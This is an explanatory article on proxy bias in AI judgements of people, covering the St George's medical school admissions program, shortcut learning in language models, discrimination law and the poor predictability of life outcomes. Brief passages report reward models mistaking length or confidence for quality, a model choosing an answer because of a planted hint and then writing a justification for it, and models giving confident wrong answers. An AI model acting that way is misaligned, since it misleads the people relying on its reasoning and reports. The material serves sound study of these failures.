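# Why AI finds it hard to understand language and judge individual people, and how this leads to proxy bias

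## What is a proxy, and how does a machine come to judge people?

Proxy bias is a systematic disadvantage to a group of people that arises because a computer model relies on information correlated with race, sex, age or another trait on which the law forbids discrimination. It can arise even if the model never receives the trait itself, because a surname or postcode can reveal enough about it. The problem matters more now that organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to score people by reading CVs, essays, case notes and interviews. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that many American workers apply for jobs through AI screeners. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work.

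Understanding language and judging individuals are both hard for AI. A model can interpret a text correctly by relying on superficial cues, and past records only weakly predict what a particular person will do. When a model has little evidence about individuals, cues about their group can make its predictions more accurate on average, but worse for people who are unlike the rest of their group.

This problem predates modern AI. A London medical school had it more than forty years ago, with a program simple enough that investigators could see the penalties it applied.

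### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. Selectors read the application forms and called about a quarter of applicants to interview, and roughly 70% of those received an offer. The first reading of the form therefore decided most applicants' chances. These figures come from *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988).

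Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and himself a selector, thought a computer could do that first reading faster and more consistently. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants, wrote a program to imitate them, and finished it in 1979. That year the program and the human selectors graded the same applicants. Lowry and Macpherson report a 90–95% correlation between the program's gradings and the panel's. IEEE Spectrum also describes the result as agreement 90 to 95% of the time, which is a different statistic. The school was satisfied, and by 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

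The application form stated the applicant's sex but had no question about race. The school deduced race from surname and place of birth, and the program used two categories, "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost an average of three points because of their sex.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, recalls passing an open office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications (Collier, 2020). Collier asked Evans to mark the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. With the same applicant marked as female and non-Caucasian, it was 37. Lower scores were better, and Evans explained that an applicant with 19 would get an interview and one with 37 would be rejected. The 18-point gap exactly matches a penalty of 15 points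 for origin and three for sex. Franglen then walked in and, when told that his program was illegal, replied that it used to be worse.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission's report came out on 25 February 1988, and a minister confirmed to the UK Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, 1988). Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of sex or racial origin. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, attributes all 60 to race and to a single year, and IEEE Spectrum puts the yearly number of applicants at 2,500. In every version, 60 is an upper estimate. Three people the school had rejected later received offers.

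The program's bias was not apparent from the makeup of the school's student body. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge's explanation is that many applicants the program had marked down got good exam results and were admitted through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places. The school admitted 37% of its non-Caucasian entrants through clearing, compared with 11% of its Caucasian entrants.

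The selection process was already biased before the computer was used, and Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), a legal study that uses the same case, points out that how an algorithm's record looks depends on whether it is compared with real human decisions or with those of an ideal, unprejudiced panel. If St George's had gone back to its old selectors, the same applicants would have lost out, and investigators would not have had the 15 points as evidence.

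### Target, label, feature, proxy

Five terms describe what happened at St George's, and they apply unchanged to the systems of today.

| Term | Meaning | At St George's |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the decision-maker wants to know about a person | Who would do well as a medical student and doctor |
| Label | What the training data record in place of the target | The selectors' past gradings |
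| Feature | A piece of input that a model can use | Exam results, surname, place of birth, sex |
| Protected trait | A characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination | Race, sex |
| Proxy | A feature that carries information about a protected trait without naming it | Surname, place of birth |

The program openly used sex as recorded on the form, without a proxy. The school inferred race from proxies and then made it an explicit category. A developer today would rarely include either trait as an input, so the debate is now about the remaining features.

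### How a model learns from labelled examples

The man who developed the St George's program watched his colleagues make decisions over a number of years and adjusted the program to fit, according to the Commission's report, quoted in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025). He put in the negative weights for "female" and "non-Caucasian" himself. Writers on AI often describe the program as trained on old admission files, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) does, but the work was more manual than that suggests.

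Machine learning automates the adjusting. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use the example of a spam filter. A developer starts with a million emails, 60% of which people have marked as spam. An algorithm searches for features that are more common in the marked emails, such as certain words, spelling errors, message length or sender, and uses those patterns to classify new mail. A bank can do the same with records of old loans and who repaid them.

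In its simplest form the model is a weighted sum:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature expressed as a number (for example, 1 for a non-European surname and 0 otherwise), each w is the weight of that feature, and b is a starting value. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The computer calculates a score for every past case, measures how far each score is from that case's label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. Modern neural networks have far more weights, arranged in a more complex way, but training sets them by the same kind of correction.

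This procedure uses only the label, not the target. If past selectors marked down applicants with non-European names, then penalizing such names reduces the error, and the computer will learn the penalty without anyone programming it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe something like this in Google's search advertising. Searches for African-American-sounding names brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record than searches for white-sounding names, presumably because the system had learned from people's clicks. Amazon had a similar problem when it tried to score CVs.

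A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of general text. A user then asks it for a judgement in a prompt, for instance to rate a CV for a nursing post. Its associations between names, places and jobs come from the text it learned from and any further training by its developer, so there may be no single set of past decisions to inspect for bias.

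### A wrong label and a revealing feature

People often confuse a label that inaccurately measures what the model is meant to predict with a feature that reveals a protected trait, but these two faults need different fixes.

Criminal risk scores are a clear example of using the wrong label. Courts in the United States have used these scores to estimate whether a person will reoffend. Nobody has a record of all reoffending, so developers use arrests instead. The MIT Media Lab notes that arrests also reflect where police patrol and whom they choose to stop. A model could therefore predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about who commits crimes. Better statistics will not fix this, because the model's predictions can only be checked against the arrests in the data.

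A proxy can be an input that reveals a characteristic such as ethnicity. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of an employer that wants to avoid applicants of a certain ethnicity and hides this by rejecting applicants from a postcode where many people of that ethnicity live. A proxy can also be a combination of inputs that nobody reading a form would notice. In their invented example, 90% of the people who drive a particular model of car, live in a particular postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A company could exploit such a pattern on purpose, but a learning algorithm can also pick it up without anyone intending it to.

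If St George's had deleted surname, birthplace and sex from its data but kept the old gradings as the label, the program would still have been trained to imitate selectors who favoured white men. Any remaining feature that correlated with origin or sex, perhaps the applicant's school or hobbies, would have helped it do so. If St George's had instead kept the surname but replaced the gradings with a sounder label, such as results in the final medical exams, the selectors' prejudice would have been gone from the label. The model could still have marked an applicant down because earlier students with similar names did worse, whatever else the applicant's form contained.

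Some proxies are legitimate. Most nurses are women, so a nursing qualification carries information about sex, but a hospital hiring a nurse should still consider it. Most useful facts about a person correlate with some protected trait to some degree, and a developer who removed them all would have little left to judge by. The concern is how much of a feature's weight comes from its relevance to the job and how much from its correlation with a protected trait. A model's accuracy figure does not separate the two. A separate section on prediction explains why models rely on that correlation at all.

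### What the law counts as discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, such as by deducting points for being a woman. Disparate impact, which European lawyers call indirect discrimination, occurs when a rule that does not mention the trait still puts a group at a disadvantage and lacks an adequate justification. The law firm Parsons Behle gives the example of a requirement that employees be able to lift 100 pounds. This may exclude far more women than men, and it is lawful only if the business needs it. Proxies mostly lead to claims of disparate impact, because the employer can truthfully say that the system was never given anyone's race or sex.

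According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the doctrine in the United States dates back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. Burrows argues that the doctrine applies the right test to any screening device, including an AI: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, called the EEOC's reading of disparate impact unconstitutional. It said the same of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which have guided American employers since 1978. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute remains in force, and the employment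 law firm Littler advises that workers can still bring disparate impact claims under federal and state law.

### Three ways to measure it

The guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is under 80% of the highest group's. St George's can serve for a worked example, with one invented number, because nobody recorded how many applicants had non-European names. Suppose it was 400 out of 2,000. If the school interviews a quarter of each group, 100 of the 400 get an interview and so do 400 of the other 1,600. Now let bias move 60 interviews from the smaller group to the larger:

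- non-European names: 40 ÷ 400 = 10%
- European names: 460 ÷ 1,600 = 28.75%
- ratio: 10 ÷ 28.75 = 0.35

The result is far below 0.8, although the 60 lost interviews amount to only 3% of all applicants. The rule is a screening device that does not measure qualifications, and an employer can answer a low ratio by showing that the test measures something the job requires. The rule also requires a count of applicants by group. The Commission recommended that minorities identify themselves on the form, though Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting them should require this.

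The false positive rate measures errors instead of selections. It is the share of people without the condition in question whom a system flags. If a welfare office screens 1,000 honest claimants for fraud and its system flags 50 of them, the rate is 5%. A system can have the same overall accuracy for two groups and still flag the innocent members of one far more often. The rate is hard to measure because someone has to find out who was innocent. The clearing figures at St George's are rare evidence about people whom a system had apparently marked down and who then proved good enough. Most rejected applicants go elsewhere, and those who rejected them never learn how they did.

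A paired test avoids that difficulty because it doesn't require knowing how good the candidate really is. The experimenter changes only a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the outcomes. The method comes from research on human recruiters, in which employers or academics judge CVs that are identical except for the name. *Gender bias in academic medicine*, itself a CV study, cites earlier work in which assessors rated a male candidate as more competent and hireable than an identical female one.

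Collier's test at Evans's desk was in effect a rough paired test on a machine. He used a single applicant and changed sex and race together, so he could not have told from the 18 points alone how much each contributed. With software, an experimenter can repeat the comparison thousands of times and vary one sign at a time. But a paired test detects only the effect of the sign that the experimenter thought to change. A model that gives a CV the same score under two different names may still be marking down the school, postcode or turn of phrase that usually comes with one of them.

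## Why do language models still take shortcuts when they read?

Training rewards a model for using any cue that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the task, so a turn of phrase can lower a person's score. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Much of the evidence about shortcuts in reading comes from natural language inference, an exercise in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or is neutral (it may or may not be true).

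### How training rewards a cue

In an invented example, a developer has 900 sentence pairs, 300 for each answer. In 150 pairs, the second sentence contains a negation such as "never", and 120 of those pairs are contradictions. At first the model only guesses. Each time it gets a contradiction containing "never" wrong, the correction raises the weights that push the answer towards "contradiction", including the one attached to "never". Neutral pairs containing "never" pull that weight back down, but the upward corrections outnumber the downward ones by four to one. The model ends up answering "contradiction" with about 80% confidence whenever the word appears.

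Comparing the two sentences would work better, but it is harder to learn. Many weights have to change together before the comparison is useful, whereas using the word takes a change to only one. Once the word has removed most of the error on those pairs, little error is left to train the model to compare the sentences. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) makes this point about the loss function, the formula that adds up a model's errors during training: if a crude rule often gives the right output, reducing the loss does little to make the model learn a better one.

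*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) tries to prove that training favours shortcuts because they take less effort to learn, but the proof assumes this difference in effort rather than establishing it for any particular cue. Models do not pick up every cue in their training data. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers planted markers in the training questions of an AI agent that could search the web or run code. A marker planted in factual questions later set off needless searches on maths problems. A marker planted in maths questions had almost no such effect on the use of code, although the researchers had set up the same imbalance in the data for both markers.

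Chatbots also go through a later stage of training, in which a second model, the reward model, scores their answers in place of people. Reward models take shortcuts too, and *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and markers of confidence among the features they mistake for quality.

### Right answers without the first sentence

The inference datasets of the 2010s contained many cues, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) explains how they got there. The makers of two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (or MNLI), gave crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that was neutral. Workers who wanted to finish quickly fell into habits. For contradictions, they used negation. Given a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote that she was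 *not* taking money for any of her sticks. For sentences that followed, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they often added a purpose. The example in the SNLI instructions also used a general word and added a purpose, which probably encouraged workers to do the same.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It chose the right answer for 67% of SNLI pairs and about 53% of MNLI pairs, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 35%. They also labeled the test pairs that this classifier got right as easy and the rest as hard. The best of three full inference systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Since 72.7% is still far better than guessing, the cues accounted for only part of the systems' performance.

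Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model given only the second sentence clearly beat always guessing the most common answer.

Words such as "no" and "never" mislead a model when they appear in a second sentence that does not contradict the first. Such pairs were rare in training. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts 206,175 training pairs in its version of MNLI, and in only 1,521 of them (0.7%) does the second sentence contain a negation and follow from the first. Standard models tended to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation, where the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second.

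McCoy and colleagues studied a different shortcut, the assumption that a second sentence follows from the first if the first contains all its words. In MNLI, 2,158 training pairs supported that rule and 261 went against it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could get them right by adding a second shortcut for negation and keeping the first. To expose the rule, they wrote pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Four systems that had scored well on MNLI mostly got under 10% correct where the rule gave the wrong answer, while random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, then among the best language models, got 0% when the subject and object changed places. Other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but its training on MNLI had done little to make it use that ability.

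### Do the old cues work on new models?

Those systems had learned the task from the datasets that contained the cues. A large language model usually gets no such training, only a prompt with the two sentences and a request for a one-word answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models this way, along with RoBERTa, an older model that they trained on the task for comparison. They then deleted every noun from both sentences and asked the same question. The contradiction about the bamboo sticks would become something like "A is not taking for any of her", which tells a human reader little but still contains the cue "not".

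They used MNLI and a later dataset, ANLI, whose makers asked people to write second sentences that would fool strong models, which left fewer cues. Because the models start from different levels of accuracy, the comparison uses the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) ÷ (accuracy on complete text − chance)

RoBERTa got 87.8% of the complete MNLI pairs right and 72.8% of the pairs without nouns. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would get 33.3% right, so without the nouns RoBERTa kept 39.5 of its 54.5 percentage points above chance, or 72%.

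| System | Accuracy on complete MNLI | Kept on MNLI without nouns | Kept on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on the task) | 87.8% | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 23% |
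| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8% | 43% | 38% |

Every system that answered directly kept more on MNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%). Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

The damaged text also led some models to favour a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where a model's provider released the scores behind its answers, which raised the figure DeepSeek kept from 22% to 49%. They could not correct the figures for Mistral and Grok, so those figures may be too low.

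Grok 4.7 is the exception to the pattern, since it kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This result can't show whether reasoning made the difference, because it comes from one model on 400 pairs per task, and Grok cannot run with its reasoning turned off for comparison. Reasoning is also susceptible to cues. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) recounts that adding to a prompt that a famous professor favours option C can lead a model to choose C and then write a justification for it.

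#### Had the models seen the test before?

MNLI has been on the internet for years, so the models might have recognised its sentences even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little sign of this. The OLMo models' training data are public, and an earlier version contained the first sentence of about 70% of the pairs in the first two of ANLI's three rounds, compared with 21% of MNLI pairs. If familiarity helped, removing the nouns should have hurt performance less on ANLI than on MNLI.

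The stronger test used 368 new pairs, whose first sentences came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most of the pairs, two models that were not in the study wrote the second sentences, some in the style of MNLI and some under instructions to avoid its known cues. Fourteen volunteers then labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the labels matched those answers. None of the eight models tested could have seen these pairs. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight still kept more of their performance on the 168 MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the 148 written to avoid the cues (37–57%). When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the pairs written to avoid the cues.

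Most pairs had only one volunteer's label, and the sentences without cues were also longer, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The agreement among the models is stronger evidence than the sizes. The eight models do not include the newest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

With the text intact, the same models got 93–98% of the cue-free pairs right, so they can work out what follows from a sentence when there is no easier way. An ordinary test score does not show which method a model used, and the model may use a different one on the next text.

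Another experiment in the same study is more relevant to judging people. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes/no questions in biomedicine. The five models compared kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they already knew the answers. Relying on prior knowledge is fine for a question about a drug, but a model that reads a caseworker's notes could also fill gaps with what is typical of people in similar circumstances, and its answer would still seem to be based on the notes.

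### Sentence patterns that stand in for subjects

Language models can use grammatical patterns as cues, as well as words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) examines patterns of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If questions about geography usually follow one pattern, a model can learn to treat the pattern itself as a sign of geography. One model answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

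To study this in a controlled setting, Shaib and colleagues gave three sizes of the OLMo-2 model extra training on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% when the same kinds of fact appeared in a pattern from another subject. The smallest model fell from 93% to 42%. Even with key words replaced by their opposites, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time if the pattern stayed the same. With random words in the right pattern, at most 28% of answers were correct, so the Paris example is an extreme case.

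Shaib and colleagues then tested models as developers had released them. In one exercise, a model had to classify the feeling in a short text, with the instruction reworded using synonyms. When the instruction followed a less familiar pattern, accuracy fell from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o and from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B. Some of that fall comes from the method, because they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, and a model tends to do worse with wordings close to those it has already failed on. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the relevant data, and they did not test reasoning models. Their earlier controlled experiment is better evidence because they chose the patterns themselves.

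An applicant's sentence patterns depend on schooling, first language and dialect, and the effects of dialect have a section of their own.

### Is language still hard for AI?

By the standards researchers set ten years ago, language models mostly no longer take shortcuts. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. Grammar does not show which is meant, and researchers hoped that only a system that knew something about trophies and suitcases could answer. One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined in 2018 consisted of similar puzzles, and the best published result on it was 49.5%, about as good as a coin toss. By 2022, several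 of the field's specialists, including former collaborators of Levesque, had published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a review that reported language models scoring over 90%.

Models then went on to do well on exams for experts. In September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, from its main index because models were already scoring near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A model this capable is unlikely to misread a CV because the grammar is complicated.

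However, an employer with 100,000 applications may not use a model of this class. Companies now sell cheap "decision models" that choose from a fixed list of options, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found prices from $14 to $859 per million tasks. Both the best models and the cheap ones still have less difficulty with grammar than with what a text leaves out or only implies.

#### Missing context

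A CV may show two years without a job. The applicant could have been ill, in prison, caring for a parent or travelling, and if the CV does not give the reason, even a skilled reader cannot work it out from the text. In the inference exercise, the right answer would be "neutral". Software that has to return a score from 0 to 100 cannot give that answer, so any assumption about the gap becomes part of the score.

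The biomedical experiment by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shows how a model can behave without enough evidence. As the passages got worse, most of the models answered "yes" more often. They still correctly answered nearly all the questions whose answer was "yes", and almost all their new errors were on the other questions, so checking only the "yes" questions would have missed the problem.

#### Implied meaning

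In a lecture published in 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice imagined a tutor writing a reference for a student applying for a philosophy post. The tutor writes only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Both statements are favourable, but the reader understands that the student is no good at philosophy, because a tutor with something better to report would have reported it. To read the letter correctly, the reader has to know what such letters normally contain and notice what is missing.

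The best models can explain Grice's example, which is in many textbooks. It is less clear how reliably they catch the same kind of implication in an unfamiliar letter, and being good at mathematics doesn't guarantee that they will. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression of a single model, and it concerns instructions rather than references.

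#### Sensitivity to wording

If a model responds to meaning, its answer should stay the same when a question is reworded. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had one model reword about 600 school science questions and another answer both versions. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the reworded questions. Some of the rewordings changed the meaning slightly, so the true effect is probably smaller. It may be smaller still in a leading model, because the two models tested were small, with 7 billion weights each.

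Test-makers still seem to regard shortcuts as an unsolved problem. AA-Symmetry, part of the decision-model index from Artificial Analysis, has 120 questions in several equivalent forms, with the options reordered, the labels swapped, or a yes/no question negated. A question scores zero if the model's preferred option changes between forms. If the preference stays the same, the score falls as the difference in the model's confidence grows. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 90% in one form and 70% in another. On a scale from 0 (chance, or 50%) to 1 (certainty), those are 0.8 and 0.4. The difference is 0.4, so the question scores 0.6. The score matters to applicants because two people with the same experience will describe that experience differently. The order of the candidates can matter too, as the section on hiring explains.

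#### Guessing

Models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

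Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right, got about 5 wrong and declined about 37. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65 right and 17 wrong, estimated from its overall score of 48 (roughly right answers minus wrong ones) and the 50% rate at which it gave a wrong answer when it didn't give a right one. It gave more right answers than Carbon, but also over three times as many wrong ones. Opus might be preferable for a quiz, but a model that leaves blanks is safer for a benefit claimant's file, because someone can fill in a blank but may never notice a made-up answer.

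Developers can evidently lower the rate without making a model less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had cut it from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. However, the test covers general facts, and a model that declines to name an obscure treaty might still rate a stranger's motivation from a cover letter.

### Can text alone give a model meaning?

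Some scholars think these failures have a deeper cause. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. By meaning they meant the relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages without ever seeing anything they describe, and starts to answer in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer, because it has never learned what object the word "stick" refers to.

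Today's chatbots readily give advice on fending off a bear with sticks. Defenders of the octopus argument can answer that people have written plenty about bears and sticks, so chatbots have learned from much more text than the octopus did. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, since defenders can attribute any success to the model having learned more patterns.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill objected to the definition itself in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. People use many words, especially abstract ones, without ever having pointed at the thing, and text contains a lot of information about how concepts relate. In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues proved that, in simplified formal languages, a learner can recover meaning from a certain kind of text if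 each expression always has the same value, but that this can become impossible if an expression's value changes with context. Human language has many expressions whose value changes with context, though it differs greatly from these formal languages in other ways.

Gemini 4 Carbon takes in images, video and speech as well as text, and developers train chatbots on people's reactions to their answers. Bender and Koller's argument was about systems that learn only from text, so it does not apply directly to these models.

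Whether or not language models understand what they read, we can expect them to make errors about people. If Bender and Koller are right, a model works from patterns in the words and will misjudge an unusual person described in ordinary words. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a model may understand the words and still take a shortcut, as BERT did even though it was able to make the relevant distinction. Even if a model reads Grice's letter as shrewdly as a professor would, it learns only what the tutor thought of the student, because the letter doesn't show how the student would have done in the job.

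## How well can anyone predict what one person will do?

Employers, courts and welfare offices have records of a person's past, but their decisions depend on what that person will do next. Researchers have tested how well detailed records predict this, and for most outcomes they predict it poorly.

### R² and skill

The usual measure of a prediction is R². To calculate it, a researcher takes people whose outcomes the model has not seen, such as their school grades at 15, and adds up the squared errors of the model's predictions. The researcher then does the same for the crudest possible method, which is to guess the average for everybody:

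R² = 1 − (model's total squared error ÷ total squared error from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0. A model that has learned false patterns can do worse than that on new people and score below 0.

R² sounds more impressive than it is because it is based on squared errors. A model reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) by a fraction of only 1 − √(1 − R²). An R² of 0.20 therefore cuts the typical error by about 11%, and an R² of 0.03 cuts it by about 1.5%. A model would need an R² of 0.75 to halve it. If guessing the average grade typically misses by 0.60 points on a four-point scale, a model with an R² of 0.20 would miss by 0.54 points, and one with an R² of 0.03 would miss by 0.59.

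Weather forecasters use "skill" to mean how much a complicated forecast improves on a simple rule, such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to people by subtracting the R² of a simple model from the R² of the best complex one. A complex model can have a high R² but no skill if a simple model based on one obvious fact predicts just as well.

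### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a prediction competition that a group of social scientists ran in 2017. They used data from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and the children, and visited homes to test and measure the children. By the time the children were nine, the study held 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

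Entrants also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training.

None of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries predicted any outcome accurately. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish* points out that the low scores for the yes/no outcomes are hard to compare with one another, because only 6% of the training families had been evicted while 21% had a caregiver who lost a job.

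The organisers also built a simple model with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries predicted only slightly better than this model, and many did worse.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two entries furthest apart were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams also made poor predictions for the same families, typically those with unusual results, such as a child with very high grades or a household that was evicted. These are usually the people a selector or caseworker wants to find.

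### 484 outcomes instead of six

Those six outcomes could have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell and colleagues used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including the child's breakfast habits and the household's income. For each outcome, they tried up to 15,160 models, varying how they prepared the data, how many features they used and what kind of formula they fitted. With that many attempts, some model will do well by luck, so they chose the best model using one part of the data and scored it on another.

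The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the winning model was no better than guessing the average. To measure skill, the researchers compared each winner with a model that used only the one feature most closely correlated with the outcome. The median gain was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

Some outcomes were much easier:

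| Outcome at age 15 | R² of winning model | R² with one feature | Skill | Cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's biological parents married to each other | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 39% |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 38% |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 36% |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 31% |
| Asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 27% |
| Household received food stamps | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 18% |
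| Median of all 484 | 0.03 | – | 0.01 | 1.5% |

Most of these either change slowly or had close equivalents in the earlier interviews. Height seems to be an exception, with a skill of 0.29, but the single feature used there was the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height relative to other children at age nine, the simple model also reached 0.62, so thousands of models had predicted height no better than these two facts could.

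Outcomes about parents were easier to predict (median R² 0.11) than outcomes about the teenagers (0.02). Scales that combined several questions were easier to predict than single questions (0.06 against 0.02), probably because chance variation in the individual answers partly cancels out. By the same logic, an employee's average performance over several years should be easier to predict than whether they will miss a particular deadline.

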